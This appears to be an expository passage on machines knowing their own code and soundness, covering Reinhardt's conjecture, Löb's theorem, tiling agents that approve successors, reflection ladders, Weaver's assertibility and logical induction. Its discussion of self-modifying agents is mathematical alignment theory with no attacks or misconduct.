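Reinhardt conjectured that a machine could know that it is factive and that it has some code, as long as it did not know which. The two claims about code differ only in the position of K:

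- **I know which program I am:** there is a program e such that I know that e lists what I know.
- **I know that I am some program:** I know that there is a program e that lists what I know.

The formal version makes these claims separately for each property. For example, the machine knows that some program lists exactly the numbers it knows to be prime. Timothy Carlson proved the conjecture in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (2000).

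Carlson's proof attaches a time to each piece of knowledge. At time 5, the machine can know that everything it knew at time 3 is true. This knowledge is not circular, because it does not cover what the machine knows at time 5. One can therefore check the machine's truthfulness at each time using only earlier times.

The times have to run through the ordinals, which continue counting past the whole numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and so on. Carlson showed that at certain very late times the machine stops learning anything new about statements that mention only earlier times. This let him erase the times, leaving one notion of knowledge and a machine that knows its own truthfulness.

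Alexander (2013), in *Fast-collapsing theories*, proves a weaker version by simpler methods and with a much shorter sequence of ordinals. His machine no longer has to satisfy introspection, and it knows only a restricted form of the consequence principle. Roughly, if a truthful machine's knowledge does not depend too delicately on its exact make-up, one can teach the machine that it is truthful and it will remain truthful. This is surprising because teaching the machine this adds to what it knows, and the claim of truthfulness has to cover the additions too.

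These results rely on a restriction in the language. K applies to statements, not to the numbers that encode them, so the machine cannot use Gödel's coding to construct the sentence "I do not know this sentence". If K were a property of code numbers, as the provability predicate is, the machine could construct that sentence and reach a contradiction even if it did not know its own program. Ordinary computers handle sentences as strings of symbols, which are easy to number, so an actual machine might have trouble staying within the restriction.

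Carlson's theorem also bears on an older dispute about human minds. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that the mind is not a machine, because for any consistent machine a person can see the truth of a sentence that the machine cannot prove. Paul Benacerraf replied in 1967 that Lucas's argument does not rule out that people are machines that cannot work out which machines they are. The physicist Roger Penrose developed an argument similar to Lucas's in 1989. Carlson's theorem does not show that people are machines, but it supports Benacerraf's reply by showing that an idealised machine can know that it is a truthful machine without contradicting itself.

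### Knowing the exact code

In *A machine that knows its own code* (2014), Alexander constructs a truthful machine that knows exactly which program it is but does not know that it is truthful.

For each number n, he writes down a set of axioms containing Peano arithmetic, the principles of logic, consequence and introspection, and the statement "program n lists exactly what I know". (The program lists the sentences in coded form, with some technical additions.) For each axiom, he also adds the statement that the machine knows it. He leaves out factivity. The machine knows whatever follows from these axioms.

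The statement that program n lists exactly what the machine knows is false for most values of n. For example, if program n prints "0 = 0" and stops, the statement implies that the machine knows nothing else, although it knows all of Peano arithmetic. But for any n, one can mechanically write another program, f(n), that lists everything that follows from the axioms for n. The recursion theorem guarantees that for some n, program n and program f(n) produce the same list. For that n, the statement is true.

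Alexander then checks that the other axioms are true. Logic never leads from truths to a falsehood, so everything the machine knows is true. This proves factivity, but from outside the machine. By Reinhardt's theorem, the machine cannot know factivity as a general principle. It can trivially add "if I know A, then A" when it has already proved A, and Löb's theorem, which the next section explains, shows that it can do so only then.

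In *The Rule of Global Necessitation*, Alexander (2012) argues that a machine can have knowledge without knowing that its knowledge is true, even though truth is part of the definition of knowledge. Alexander cites Gödel's point, from a 1951 lecture, that mathematicians may be convinced that mathematics is sound, perhaps by its long record of success, without having a mathematical proof that it is. Alexander also resists the term "believing machine", since it would suggest that the machine might assert something false. The choice of term makes little difference to whether the machine can endorse its own rules, because under either one it lacks a general assurance that its conclusions are true.

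### Machines that know about one another

*Self-referential theories* (Alexander 2020) extends both kinds of result to an infinite collection of machines. Suppose we rank the machines so that no sequence of lower and lower machines goes on forever. Alexander shows that every machine can then know the exact code of every machine, including itself, and that all the machines below it are truthful. Alternatively, each machine can know that it and all the machines below it are truthful, and that every machine has some code, but know the exact codes only of the machines below it.

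Alexander proves that there is no endless chain of machines in which each machine knows the next one's exact code and knows that the next one is truthful. The result applies to machines that are truthful and know Peano arithmetic and some basic facts about computable ordinals, the ordinals that a program can describe.

His proof measures each machine by how far up the ordinals its knowledge reaches. Suppose machine A knows machine B's code and knows that B is truthful. A can then find every description that B accepts as describing an ordinal, and conclude that they are all correct. This lets A describe an ordinal larger than all of them, which B cannot do, so A's knowledge reaches further than B's. If each machine in an endless chain knew these two things about the next, the ordinals measuring the machines would keep getting smaller forever, which is impossible for ordinals.

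The same argument shows that two machines cannot vouch for each other, since each would have to reach further than the other. It also shows that a machine cannot vouch for itself, which gives a new proof of Reinhardt's theorem for machines that know about ordinals. Machines without that knowledge can form some endless chains, although Alexander's proof does not construct one.

In these results, the stronger machine verifies the weaker one. A machine building a more capable successor needs confidence in a machine stronger than itself, as the next section discusses.

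### Machines that are less than ideal

The theorems concern machines that know every logical consequence of what they know. Real computers run out of time and memory, so they might never find a contradiction in their knowledge. Alexander uses himself as an example. He accepts Peano arithmetic and, on other people's authority, that four colours are enough for any map. But he also says he does not know the four-colour theorem, because he is sure he will never find a proof himself. An ideal reasoner would find this inconsistent if the theorem follows from axioms it knows. Alexander expects to hold these views all his life without running into the contradiction.

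Reinhardt's argument is only a few lines long, so a real machine has less protection against it. Any machine that can write a page of mathematics could carry it out. A machine that believed both claims about itself could avoid the contradiction only by failing to make a short and obvious inference.

Real machines make mistakes, and one that knows it sometimes draws false conclusions can know its code without contradiction, because it does not claim that all its beliefs are true. But if a fallible machine believes that it is infallible, and correctly believes that program 5000 is its code, it can still derive G. Program 5000 will then list G. The machine can verify this by running the program, so it will believe both G and "not G". This argument does not require the machine's other beliefs to be true. Alexander cites a related 1980 theorem by Richmond Thomason, which shows that if belief is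 a property of code numbers, a reasoner that believes in its own soundness and satisfies the principles of logic, consequence and introspection will believe every sentence.

A machine can avoid this contradiction by being wrong about its code. Suppose the small reasoner has accepted the reflection schema for Peano arithmetic, but believes that its code is still the program that lists only the theorems of Peano arithmetic. It can consistently believe that everything it knows about arithmetic is true, but only because its belief about its code is out of date. It can now prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which that program will never list.

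### Giving a machine its code

Suppose engineers give Carlson's machine a printout of its program and tell it, "This is your code." The printout is accurate until the machine accepts that statement. The machine then knows something new, so the printout no longer describes it.

The engineers could instead tell the machine, "This was your code until this morning." The machine can accept that and still believe that everything it knew until this morning was true. It can then prove that its earlier self was consistent, because it now knows more than its earlier self did.

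If the engineers want the machine to know its current code, they can use the recursion theorem to choose a program that already takes their announcement into account. Alexander's machine works this way, so it must lack a general belief in its own truthfulness. If the engineers tried to add that belief, the machine would have to reject either it or the claim about its code, contradict itself, or not draw the inference that leads to the contradiction.

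In these theorems, a machine's code can be any program that produces the same list, even one that works quite differently from the program the machine runs. This makes Reinhardt's theorem stronger, since a machine that knows its own factivity cannot identify even an equivalent program. But it also means that a machine could know its code in this sense without knowing how it reaches its conclusions. Defining code by the list also assumes that the machine runs undisturbed. If a machine learns from observations, its code determines what it would conclude from each possible series of observations, but not which observations it will make.

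Even a machine's own program may not show its inference rules in a useful form. A neural network's program is a set of fairly simple instructions and a huge collection of numbers set by training. Those numbers don't state which inferences the network draws, so even with a perfect copy of them, the network could not compare them directly with a theory of good reasoning. A later section covers the empirical question of whether language models can report their own reasoning in some other way.

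Alexander argues that a truthful machine that knew its own code could be useful even if it did not know it was truthful. This is plausible when people can check the machine from outside, as Davis and Myreen did when they used a separate prover to show that Milawa was sound. But a machine that changes its own rules without outside help has to decide how far to rely on the reasoning behind the change.

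## Why a machine cannot prove its own rules sound

Someone who accepts the axioms and rules of a formal system will usually accept that whatever it proves is true. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) describes this step as natural. A machine deciding whether to rely on its own rules would ideally prove that they are sound in this sense, which means proving □A → A (if A is provable, then A is true) for every statement A. Löb's theorem shows that it can prove this only for statements it can already prove.

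### Löb's theorem

Gödel constructed a sentence that states its own unprovability and showed that a consistent system does not prove it. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that states its own provability. Such a sentence could be true and provable, or false and unprovable, with no obvious contradiction either way. Löb showed that it is always provable. His answer follows from a more general theorem that if a system proves □A → A, where □A means "A is provable in the system", then it proves A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the theorem and its proof.

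Suppose A is a conjecture that nobody has proved or refuted. A mathematician can say that if Peano arithmetic proves A, then A is true, without knowing whether a proof exists. But Peano arithmetic can prove that conditional only if it can prove A.

Every instance of the schema is true of the whole numbers, including the instances Peano arithmetic cannot prove, as Nogina (2014) points out in *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic*. She also considers a version that names a particular proof, "if the number p codes a proof of A, then A". Peano arithmetic proves every instance of this version. If p codes a proof of A, then Peano arithmetic proves A, and the conditional follows. If p does not, Peano arithmetic can prove that by calculation, and the conditional follows because its first half is false. The reasoner can therefore confirm the conclusion of any particular proof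 it has, but it cannot give a general assurance about proofs it has not seen.

Löb's proof uses three properties of the provability predicate, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

1. If the system proves A, then it proves □A. Checking a proof is a calculation, and the system can carry it out.
2. The system proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). If there are proofs of "A implies B" and of A, joining them and adding one use of modus ponens gives a proof of B.
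3. The system proves □A → □□A. This is the first condition again, but as a theorem of the system: if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. For any A, the technique behind the self-printing program gives a sentence B that the system proves equivalent to □B → A. B means "if this sentence is provable, then A". Now suppose the system proves □A → A for a particular A. It can then prove each of the following lines.

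1. B → (□B → A). This is one half of the equivalence that defines B.
2. □(B → (□B → A)). The system has just proved line 1, so by the first condition it proves that line 1 is provable.
3. □B → □(□B → A). By the second condition, if B is provable, then so is the conditional that follows from it.
4. □B → (□□B → □A). By the second condition again, if B is provable, and it is also provable that B is provable, then A is provable.
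5. □B → □□B. This is the third condition.
6. □B → □A. Lines 4 and 5 together show that if B is provable, so is A.
7. □B → A. The assumption □A → A allows the step from "A is provable" to A.
8. B. Line 7 is the very statement to which B is equivalent.
9. □B. The system has now proved B, so by the first condition it proves that B is provable.
10. A. This follows from lines 7 and 9 by modus ponens.

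Lines 1 to 6 hold for any statement A, true or false. The later lines depend on the assumption that the system can infer A from "A is provable".

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is the contradiction 0 = 1. The system can prove that 0 is not 1, so within it □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to "not □(0 = 1)", which expresses the system's consistency. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1, so a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. This argument does not apply to Rosser's predicate, under which a system can prove its own "consistency", because that predicate does not satisfy all three conditions.

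### The same thought as an axiom and as a rule

The third proposed change to the small reasoner was to add the reflection schema, "if my system proves A, then A". The phrase "my system" is ambiguous because adding the schema changes the system. If it refers to the old system, the addition is safe as long as that system is sound, but the new system has no reflection schema for itself.

If "my system" refers to the enlarged system, new axioms included, that system is inconsistent. It is easy to construct, again using the technique of the self-printing program. For every sentence A, it has the axiom □A → A, where □ now means provability in this same system. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves every A, including 0 = 1.

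The reasoner could instead adopt a rule that lets it infer A once it has proved □A. The logician Rohit Parikh introduced this rule in 1971. *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (2018) gives the condition under which the rule adds no theorems: the system must be right whenever it proves that there is a number with some mechanically checkable property, such as coding a proof of A. This condition is weaker than general soundness. If such a system proves □A, then a proof of A exists, so A was already a theorem.

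Some consistent systems fail this condition. Harrison gives the example of Peano arithmetic with the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" added. This system proves that 0 = 1 is provable, so the rule would let it infer 0 = 1.

Unlike the rule, the schema also applies to suppositions, though the two seem to express the same thought. In line 7 of Löb's proof, the system uses □A → A while supposing □B, before it has proved that A is provable (□A). The rule would not permit this step, because it applies only once the system has proved □A.

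The rule can make proofs much shorter. In a 2007 exchange about theorem provers, Rob Arthan reported that one called Nuprl had such a rule, and asked whether there was any theoretical reason to expect it to save work. Solovay (2007) replied with a result in *Reflection Principles and Proof Speed-up*. Let f be any function, however fast it grows, computed by a program that Peano arithmetic can prove always finishes. Then there is a theorem A whose smallest proof has a code number greater than f(m), where m is the code number of the smallest proof of □A. Showing that a proof exists can therefore be far easier than writing one out. Milawa's upgrades save work in a similar way.

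*Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) notes that Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the rule adds no theorems. Suppose it could. The rule turns a proof of □(0 = 1) into a proof of 0 = 1, so Peano arithmetic could prove that if □(0 = 1) is provable, so is 0 = 1. In symbols this is □□(0 = 1) → □(0 = 1), which has the form □C → C, where C is the statement □(0 = 1). By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic would then prove C, which is the false statement that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The rule is harmless, but the small reasoner has to adopt it without a proof of that.

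### An agent that builds its successor

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to machines that change themselves. Their paper, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, models an agent that takes an action only after proving that the action serves its goal. One action it can take is to build another agent that follows the same policy.

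Suppose the agent runs the heating in a greenhouse, and its goal is that the greenhouse never freezes. It reasons in a formal system T, which includes a description of the greenhouse. Let S(x) be the statement that action x is safe for the plants. The agent takes an action x only if it finds a proof of S(x) in T. It is now considering whether to replace itself with a faster version that uses the same system and the same test. To approve the replacement, it would like to argue as follows:

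1. If the successor takes action x, then □S(x).
2. If □S(x), then S(x).
3. So if the successor takes action x, then S(x).

The agent can prove the first line for every x by reading the successor's code, which never activates the heating controls without a valid proof. But the second line is an instance of the reflection schema for T, the agent's own system. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove the second line for a particular action only if it can prove that the action is safe. If it could prove the line for every action, it could prove that every action is safe, including unsafe ones such as turning off the heating in January.

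The agent would not need the second line if it knew what its successor would do, because it could then prove separately that each of those actions was safe. But a successor is worth building mainly because it will find good actions its builder would not have found. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this observation the Vingean principle, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict what anything smarter than them will do. A chess player cannot predict each move of a program stronger than she is, because if she could, she would play as well as it does. She can still be confident that it will beat her, but her confidence has to rest on how it chooses its moves.

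The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, illustrates the difference with two military machines. Existing techniques might verify that a drone obeys certain rules of engagement. But an artificial general commanding a whole war would have to devise strategies nobody had foreseen, so nobody could check each one beforehand. Similarly, the greenhouse agent can check any proof its successor shows it, but it has to decide whether to build the successor before those proofs exist.

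Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give a version in which the agent compares expected results. The agent has a default action for each situation and a clever component that it does not fully trust. This component may suggest an alternative with a proof that it is expected to do at least as well as the default, and the agent follows the suggestion if the proof is valid. A human designer can easily see that this is safe, because the agent takes either the default action or one that is provably no worse, and what T proves is true. The agent cannot use this argument to approve a successor with the same design, because it cannot prove that what T proves is true. If it could, Löb's theorem would also let it prove that the successor's default action was the worst one available.

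An agent that requires proof that its later choices will be good cannot produce that proof even for an exact copy of itself. The difficulty applies to leaving the code unchanged as well as to ambitious redesigns, because this model treats both as choices about what will run next.

### A ladder of weaker systems

The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Fallenstein and Soares describe the simplest way to arrange this, starting from the standard axioms of set theory. With Peano arithmetic at the bottom, the ladder is:

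- T0 is Peano arithmetic.
- T1 is T0 with the reflection schema for T0 added.
- T2 is T1 with the reflection schema for T1 added.
- Each later system adds the reflection schema for the one before it, up to T7.

(The ladder uses a slightly stronger form of the schema, which covers all numbers at once: for every number n, if the lower system proves that n has some property, then n has it.)

An agent that reasons in T7 can approve a successor that reasons in T6. The second line of its argument is now "if T6 proves S(x), then S(x)", which follows from the axioms of T7. The successor can approve one that reasons in T5, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent reasons in T0, and the argument cannot justify another rewrite.

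The agent also loses some mathematical ability with each step down. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new copies of its remaining parts after each cut. The player always wins, whatever order she cuts them in. Peano arithmetic proves this for each height of hydra, but it does not prove the general statement about all heights. T1 proves the general statement because Peano arithmetic can prove that it has a proof for every height, and T1 adds the principle that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. An agent that moves down from T1 to T0 loses this theorem.

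An agent that demands the full schema cannot avoid some loss of this kind. Suppose it reasons in T and proves that everything its successor's system proves is true. It can then prove that the successor's system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the successor's system cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. So a consistent successor cannot prove at least one theorem that its builder could.

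An agent that starts with a higher system can justify more rewrites, but still only finitely many. If it starts with T1,000,000, it can justify a million. Logicians can also combine all the numbered systems into one, called Tω, which proves each of them sound. But an agent that uses Tω has to choose a particular numbered system for its successor, and only finitely many steps remain below that one. Extending the sequence further through the ordinals doesn't help either, because ordinals cannot keep getting smaller forever. The same fact limited Alexander's chains of machines.

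### Whether the obstacle matters for real machines

No working system requires such proofs before it changes itself. Coding agents that edit their own codebases run the new version on test tasks and keep it if it does well. Fallenstein and Soares themselves call it unrealistic to assume that an agent reasons about its surroundings by formal logic, and MIRI's *New report*, from 2015, acknowledges that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

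Even where proof matters, an agent might avoid the obstacle by choosing successors that are easy to verify. Programmers can sometimes divide all the states a program could reach into a finite number of groups and check every possible move between groups. This shows that the program never reaches a forbidden state, so nobody has to trust any proof the program might find. The method suits a heating controller but is much less promising for a program that will invent new designs, some of which will invent others, because nobody can yet list the states those designs could reach.

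Bill Hibbard raises a different doubt in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). A proof about the environment depends on assumed probabilities for what the agent will observe and for whether its memory is accurate. Hibbard considers those assumptions arbitrary, so he regards the proofs as no more reliable than statistical calculations. He is right about the greenhouse, where a proof in T is only as good as T's description of the heater. But source code is a mathematical object, and a proof about what a program does when it runs correctly does not need those assumptions. Fallenstein and Soares expect machines to use logic mainly for such proofs, when they need very high confidence in a successor's code. People already use formal methods for software that has to be extremely reliable, such as autopilots.

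The dispute is therefore largely about how far the model generalises. A review published by Open Philanthropy says MIRI believes that obstacles to proof will also be obstacles for practical reasoners meant to be robust, although a comment there adds that this does not quite capture the view. The proof of Löb's theorem gives this belief some support, because it uses no numbers or axioms of arithmetic and needs only a reasoner that can refer to its own statements and whose conclusions satisfy the three conditions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists, philosophers and computer scientists use to model agents, become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences. One of these logics, KD45, allows an agent's beliefs to be false but still implies that the agent believes them to be true, which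 is enough for a contradiction, as in Thomason's theorem.

Real reasoners may not satisfy the conditions. As with Reinhardt's argument, a reasoner that misses some consequences of its beliefs may never reach the contradiction. But a machine that tried to write out its full grounds for trusting itself would come closer to satisfying the conditions.

Fallenstein and Soares also give an example, which they call the procrastination paradox, in which too much self-trust causes trouble without any formal proofs. An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that waiting is fine, because its later self will either press the button or find a good argument that the button will still get pressed after that. The later self reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. An agent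 that reasons in ordinary set theory does press it, because the same obstacle that blocks harmless rewrites keeps the agent from trusting its later self enough to make this argument.

Replacing proof with probability does not automatically solve the problem. Fallenstein found that one early system of probabilistic logic, designed to avoid Löb's theorem, allowed the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. However, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle itself does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. The paper also sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve their properties.

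People also trust their reasoning without having proved it sound, and a machine could do the same. The greenhouse agent might believe that T is sound and approve its successor on that basis. But if it uses this belief as a premise, it reasons in a stronger system, T plus "T is sound", which is the first step of the ladder again. It can trust a successor that reasons in T alone. A successor that shares the belief reasons in the stronger system, which the belief does not cover. If the agent kept the belief out of its reasoning, it would still be reasoning in T, but it could not use the belief to approve a successor.

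## Ways to keep some trust in one's own reasoning

When a reasoner accepts that its own system is sound, it moves to a stronger system, whose soundness it has not yet accepted. Every known way to avoid this requires giving up something, such as part of arithmetic or the demand for certainty.

### Adding soundness again and again

The most direct repair is to accept the stronger system too, then the one after that, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* describes the axioms added at each step as partial expressions of soundness. In 1939 Alan Turing studied a version in which each new system adds only the statement that the previous one is consistent. One can then combine T0, T1, T2 and so on into a single system, Tω, add the statement that Tω is consistent, and continue.

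Suppose every number has some property, and a calculation can check the property for any given number. Turing proved that some system the process produces at step ω + 1, just past the first infinite stage, proves that every number has the property. In 1962 Solomon Feferman added a stronger reflection principle at each step and showed that suitable sequences of systems eventually prove every truth of arithmetic.

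The difficulty is finding a suitable sequence. To combine infinitely many systems, a reasoner needs a program that lists them, and Turing's proof uses a peculiar one. For the statement that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, for example, the program checks the even numbers in turn, and after each success it adds the next of the ordinary systems T0, T1, T2 and so on to its list. If it ever finds a counterexample, it instead adds U plus "U is consistent", where U is the combination of everything on the program's own list.

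A counterexample would therefore make U prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem U would be inconsistent. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication. The next system after U has the axiom "U is consistent", so it proves that there is no counterexample.

If the statement about primes is true, U is the combination of T0, T1, T2 and so on, and the proof is sound. But if the statement is false, the same construction produces an inconsistent system that also "proves" it. To tell which system it has, the machine must determine whether the program will ever find a counterexample, which was the original question. No program can pick out exactly the safe descriptions of infinite stages.

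A machine can still use the stages it can describe plainly, such as T7 or Tω. It then has grounds to trust every system it used earlier, but not the one it uses now.

### Arithmetic too weak for Gödel's theorem

A system can prove its own consistency if it assumes less about numbers. Gödel's argument depends on combining the codes of proofs into larger numbers that code longer proofs. *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (Willard, 2001) builds systems on subtraction, division and other operations that never give a result larger than their inputs. Such a system can express 3 × 4 = 12 as a fact about dividing 12, but it does not assume that every pair of numbers has a product.

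Willard then adds an axiom that means, roughly, "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this sentence". One can write such a sentence for any formal system. Willard's systems remain consistent when it is added, but adding it to Peano arithmetic produces a contradiction, because the enlarged system proves its own consistency.

How much arithmetic these systems lose depends on which proofs their consistency claims cover. One version assumes that any two numbers have a sum, but it rules out only proofs of 0 = 1 that never use an intermediate result. Another version rules out ordinary proofs of 0 = 1, which can use modus ponens freely, but it cannot assume even that every number has a next one. Willard cites a theorem by Robert Solovay, building on work by Pavel Pudlák, that leaves little room for improvement. It shows that if a consistent system assumes every number has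 a next one and includes enough facts about subtraction and division, it cannot rule out an ordinary proof of 0 = 1 from its own axioms.

Willard's systems also prove a limited version of the reflection schema, which says that if the system has a proof of A, then A holds for numbers up to x, provided that x is not too close to the largest number known to exist. In one version, x qualifies if some number is greater than x + 1. Every natural number does qualify, but the system cannot prove this.

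Willard admits that the systems are awkward. They keep every general law of Peano arithmetic that a calculation can check number by number, once the law is rewritten using subtraction and division. They lose guarantees that large numbers exist, which a machine would need when reasoning about programs. For example, a simple sorting program that compares every item in a list with every other takes about n × n steps for n items, so a machine that cannot prove that n × n exists cannot prove that the program always finishes.

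### Changing the logic

In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver keeps ordinary arithmetic and adds the concept of assertibility, which obeys a weaker logic. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. Weaver's axioms include "if A, then A is assertible", but not the reverse, and they do not assume that a statement about assertibility must be either true or false.

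These omissions prevent a paradox. Let L be the statement "L is not assertible". If L were true, Weaver's axiom would make it assertible, but L states that it is not, so L is false. If we could also infer A from "A is assertible", we could conclude that L is not assertible, because otherwise it would be true. But that is what L states, so L would be both true and false.

Weaver's system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. To use this, he gives agents a rule that whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. Suppose the greenhouse agent has an assistant that reports only that it has proved, in the agent's own system, that opening the vents is safe. Weaver's rule lets the agent act on this report. If the agent had to establish the safety claim itself, it would first have to check the proof line by line.

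The rule also helps when an agent cannot prove a general law but knows that every instance of it is provable. For example, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but it can prove that, for every number n, there is a proof that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. In Weaver's system, the general law is then assertible.

An outsider has good reason to install the rule, because Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, his system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. The agent follows the rule but cannot itself derive this safety claim.

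A successor that acts on its own is a harder case, because the agent building it must endorse all its future judgements at once. Weaver lets the agent act if it can prove a statement of the form "it is assertible that it is assertible that … the goal will be achieved", with many layers of "it is assertible that". The successor must meet the same condition with one layer fewer. To stop the layers from running out, Weaver counts them with symbols κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, and adds the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on forever. Any finite number of these axioms can hold together, but no ordinary whole numbers satisfy them all. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number. On that reading, the number of layers is finite, but the agent does not know how many are left.

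*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* gives up introspection, so an agent can believe A without believing that it believes A. This blocks Löb's proof, which needs introspection at its fifth line. In the proposed logics, an agent can believe A only if it considers it possible that it knows A. The paper rejects as overconfident the stronger principle that an agent believes it knows everything it believes.

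Even without introspection, the logics can still lead to paradox, because they assume that whatever the agent knows is true and that it knows whatever the logic proves. Consider the sentence "I do not know this sentence". If I knew it, it would be true, so I would not know it. Therefore I do not know it. But this is what the sentence states, so I have proved it, and by the second assumption I know it, which is a contradiction. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a paradox of this kind in 1960 that does not use introspection. Carlson's machine avoids the paradox because its language cannot express the sentence, but the 2024 logics are meant for agents that can express sentences like it.

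This argument does not make their treatment of belief inconsistent, because the agent does not assume that its beliefs are true. If it also believed that whatever it believes is true, the sentence "I do not believe this sentence" would produce a contradiction in almost the same way. The repair therefore keeps the treatment of belief consistent, but it does not give the agent trust in its own beliefs.

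### Nearly exact beliefs about one's own probabilities

A reasoner that uses probabilities can be almost right about itself. Tarski's theorem shows that a language cannot contain a predicate for its own truths, but in 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a loophole. The language can contain a symbol for the probabilities that a reasoner gives to its statements, including statements about those probabilities.

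Let P(A) be the probability that the reasoner gives to A. For every statement A and all fractions a and b, the reasoner satisfies the schema

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

For example, if the system gives A a probability of 0.42, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.41 and 0.43, and also between 0.4199 and 0.4201, but it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.42.

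Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, shows why it matters that the reasoner is slightly unsure of its own probabilities. Its example is the statement "you assign this statement a probability less than 30%". The statement is true if the reasoner assigns it 29% and false if it assigns 30%, so a reasoner that knows its own probabilities exactly has no consistent answer. The reasoner in the 2013 result assigns 30%, but is unsure whether its probability is very slightly below that. It thinks there is about a 30% chance that it is, which matches the probability it gives to the statement.

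The proof shows that a suitable set of probabilities exists but gives no way to compute it. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that the schema also leaves room for bad decisions. Let S be the statement "I give this statement a probability below 10%". The agent can take $5, or a bet that pays $10 if S is false. It gives S a probability of 10%, so the bet should be worth $9 on average. But the agent can be certain that it will take the $5 and also believe that S would probably be true if it bet, which makes taking the $5 look right. The schema allows this because it does not constrain what the agent believes would follow from an action it is certain not to take.

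### A button that every version leaves to the next

Fallenstein found a form of the procrastination paradox in this probabilistic system, where each version of an agent trusts the next to make sure a button gets pressed, and none ever presses it. An agent on the ladder of weaker systems could not delay forever. Starting from T7, it could delay seven times. The version that reasons in T0 has no lower system to trust, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button.

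A good repair would let an agent safely rewrite itself any number of times without letting it delay forever. Fallenstein and Soares describe one that uses an infinite sequence of sound systems. Each system can prove that the next is right about a limited class of statements, which claim that something holds at every time t and can be checked by calculation for any particular t. "The greenhouse never freezes" belongs to this class if a program can calculate the temperature at any given time. "Someone eventually presses the button" does not, because no calculation up to a particular time can refute it. An agent using these systems can therefore approve any number of successors that keep the plants warm, but it cannot use the same argument to justify leaving the button unpressed forever.

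Alexander's proof that certain endless chains of machines are impossible does not apply here, because it requires each machine to trust the next one's claims about ordinals, and these systems do not provide that trust. Fallenstein and Soares extend the result to agents that compare total rewards, provided the rewards and discounts are computable and later rewards count for less. This keeps much of what would make proof useful to a self-modifying machine, but the machine's trust in a successor never becomes general.

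### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI, relies on a record of successful prediction rather than a proof of reliability. It describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day, while a theorem prover slowly works through the proofs.

The probabilities act as prices. A share in statement A pays $1 if A is true and nothing if A is false. If the program gives A a probability of 0.3 today, traders, which are also programs, can buy or sell shares in A for 30 cents. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The possible values on a given day are those the holdings would have under each way of labelling statements true or false that is consistent with the theorems found so far.

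A program is called a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which requires that no efficient trader can exploit the market. A trader is efficient if the time it takes on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

To see how the criterion leads to good predictions, suppose a program quickly produces a new theorem every day, although each takes years to prove. If the market kept pricing these theorems at 60 cents, a trader could buy a share in each, wait for the proofs and make 40 cents every time. The prices must therefore approach $1 long before the proofs arrive. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

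Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists by constructing one. It simulates a growing collection of traders, limits their budgets and combines them into a single trading firm. On day n, it searches for prices at which the firm's trades can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true, so the firm's total gains never exceed one dollar. Such prices always exist because a trader's order may change only slightly when a price changes slightly.

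The same method also works for statements about its own prices. Suppose each day there is a statement meaning "my price today is below 80 cents". Traders buy the statement if its price is clearly below 80 cents and sell it if the price is clearly above, so over time the price settles extremely close to 80 cents. This resembles the 2013 result, except that a program can compute the prices.

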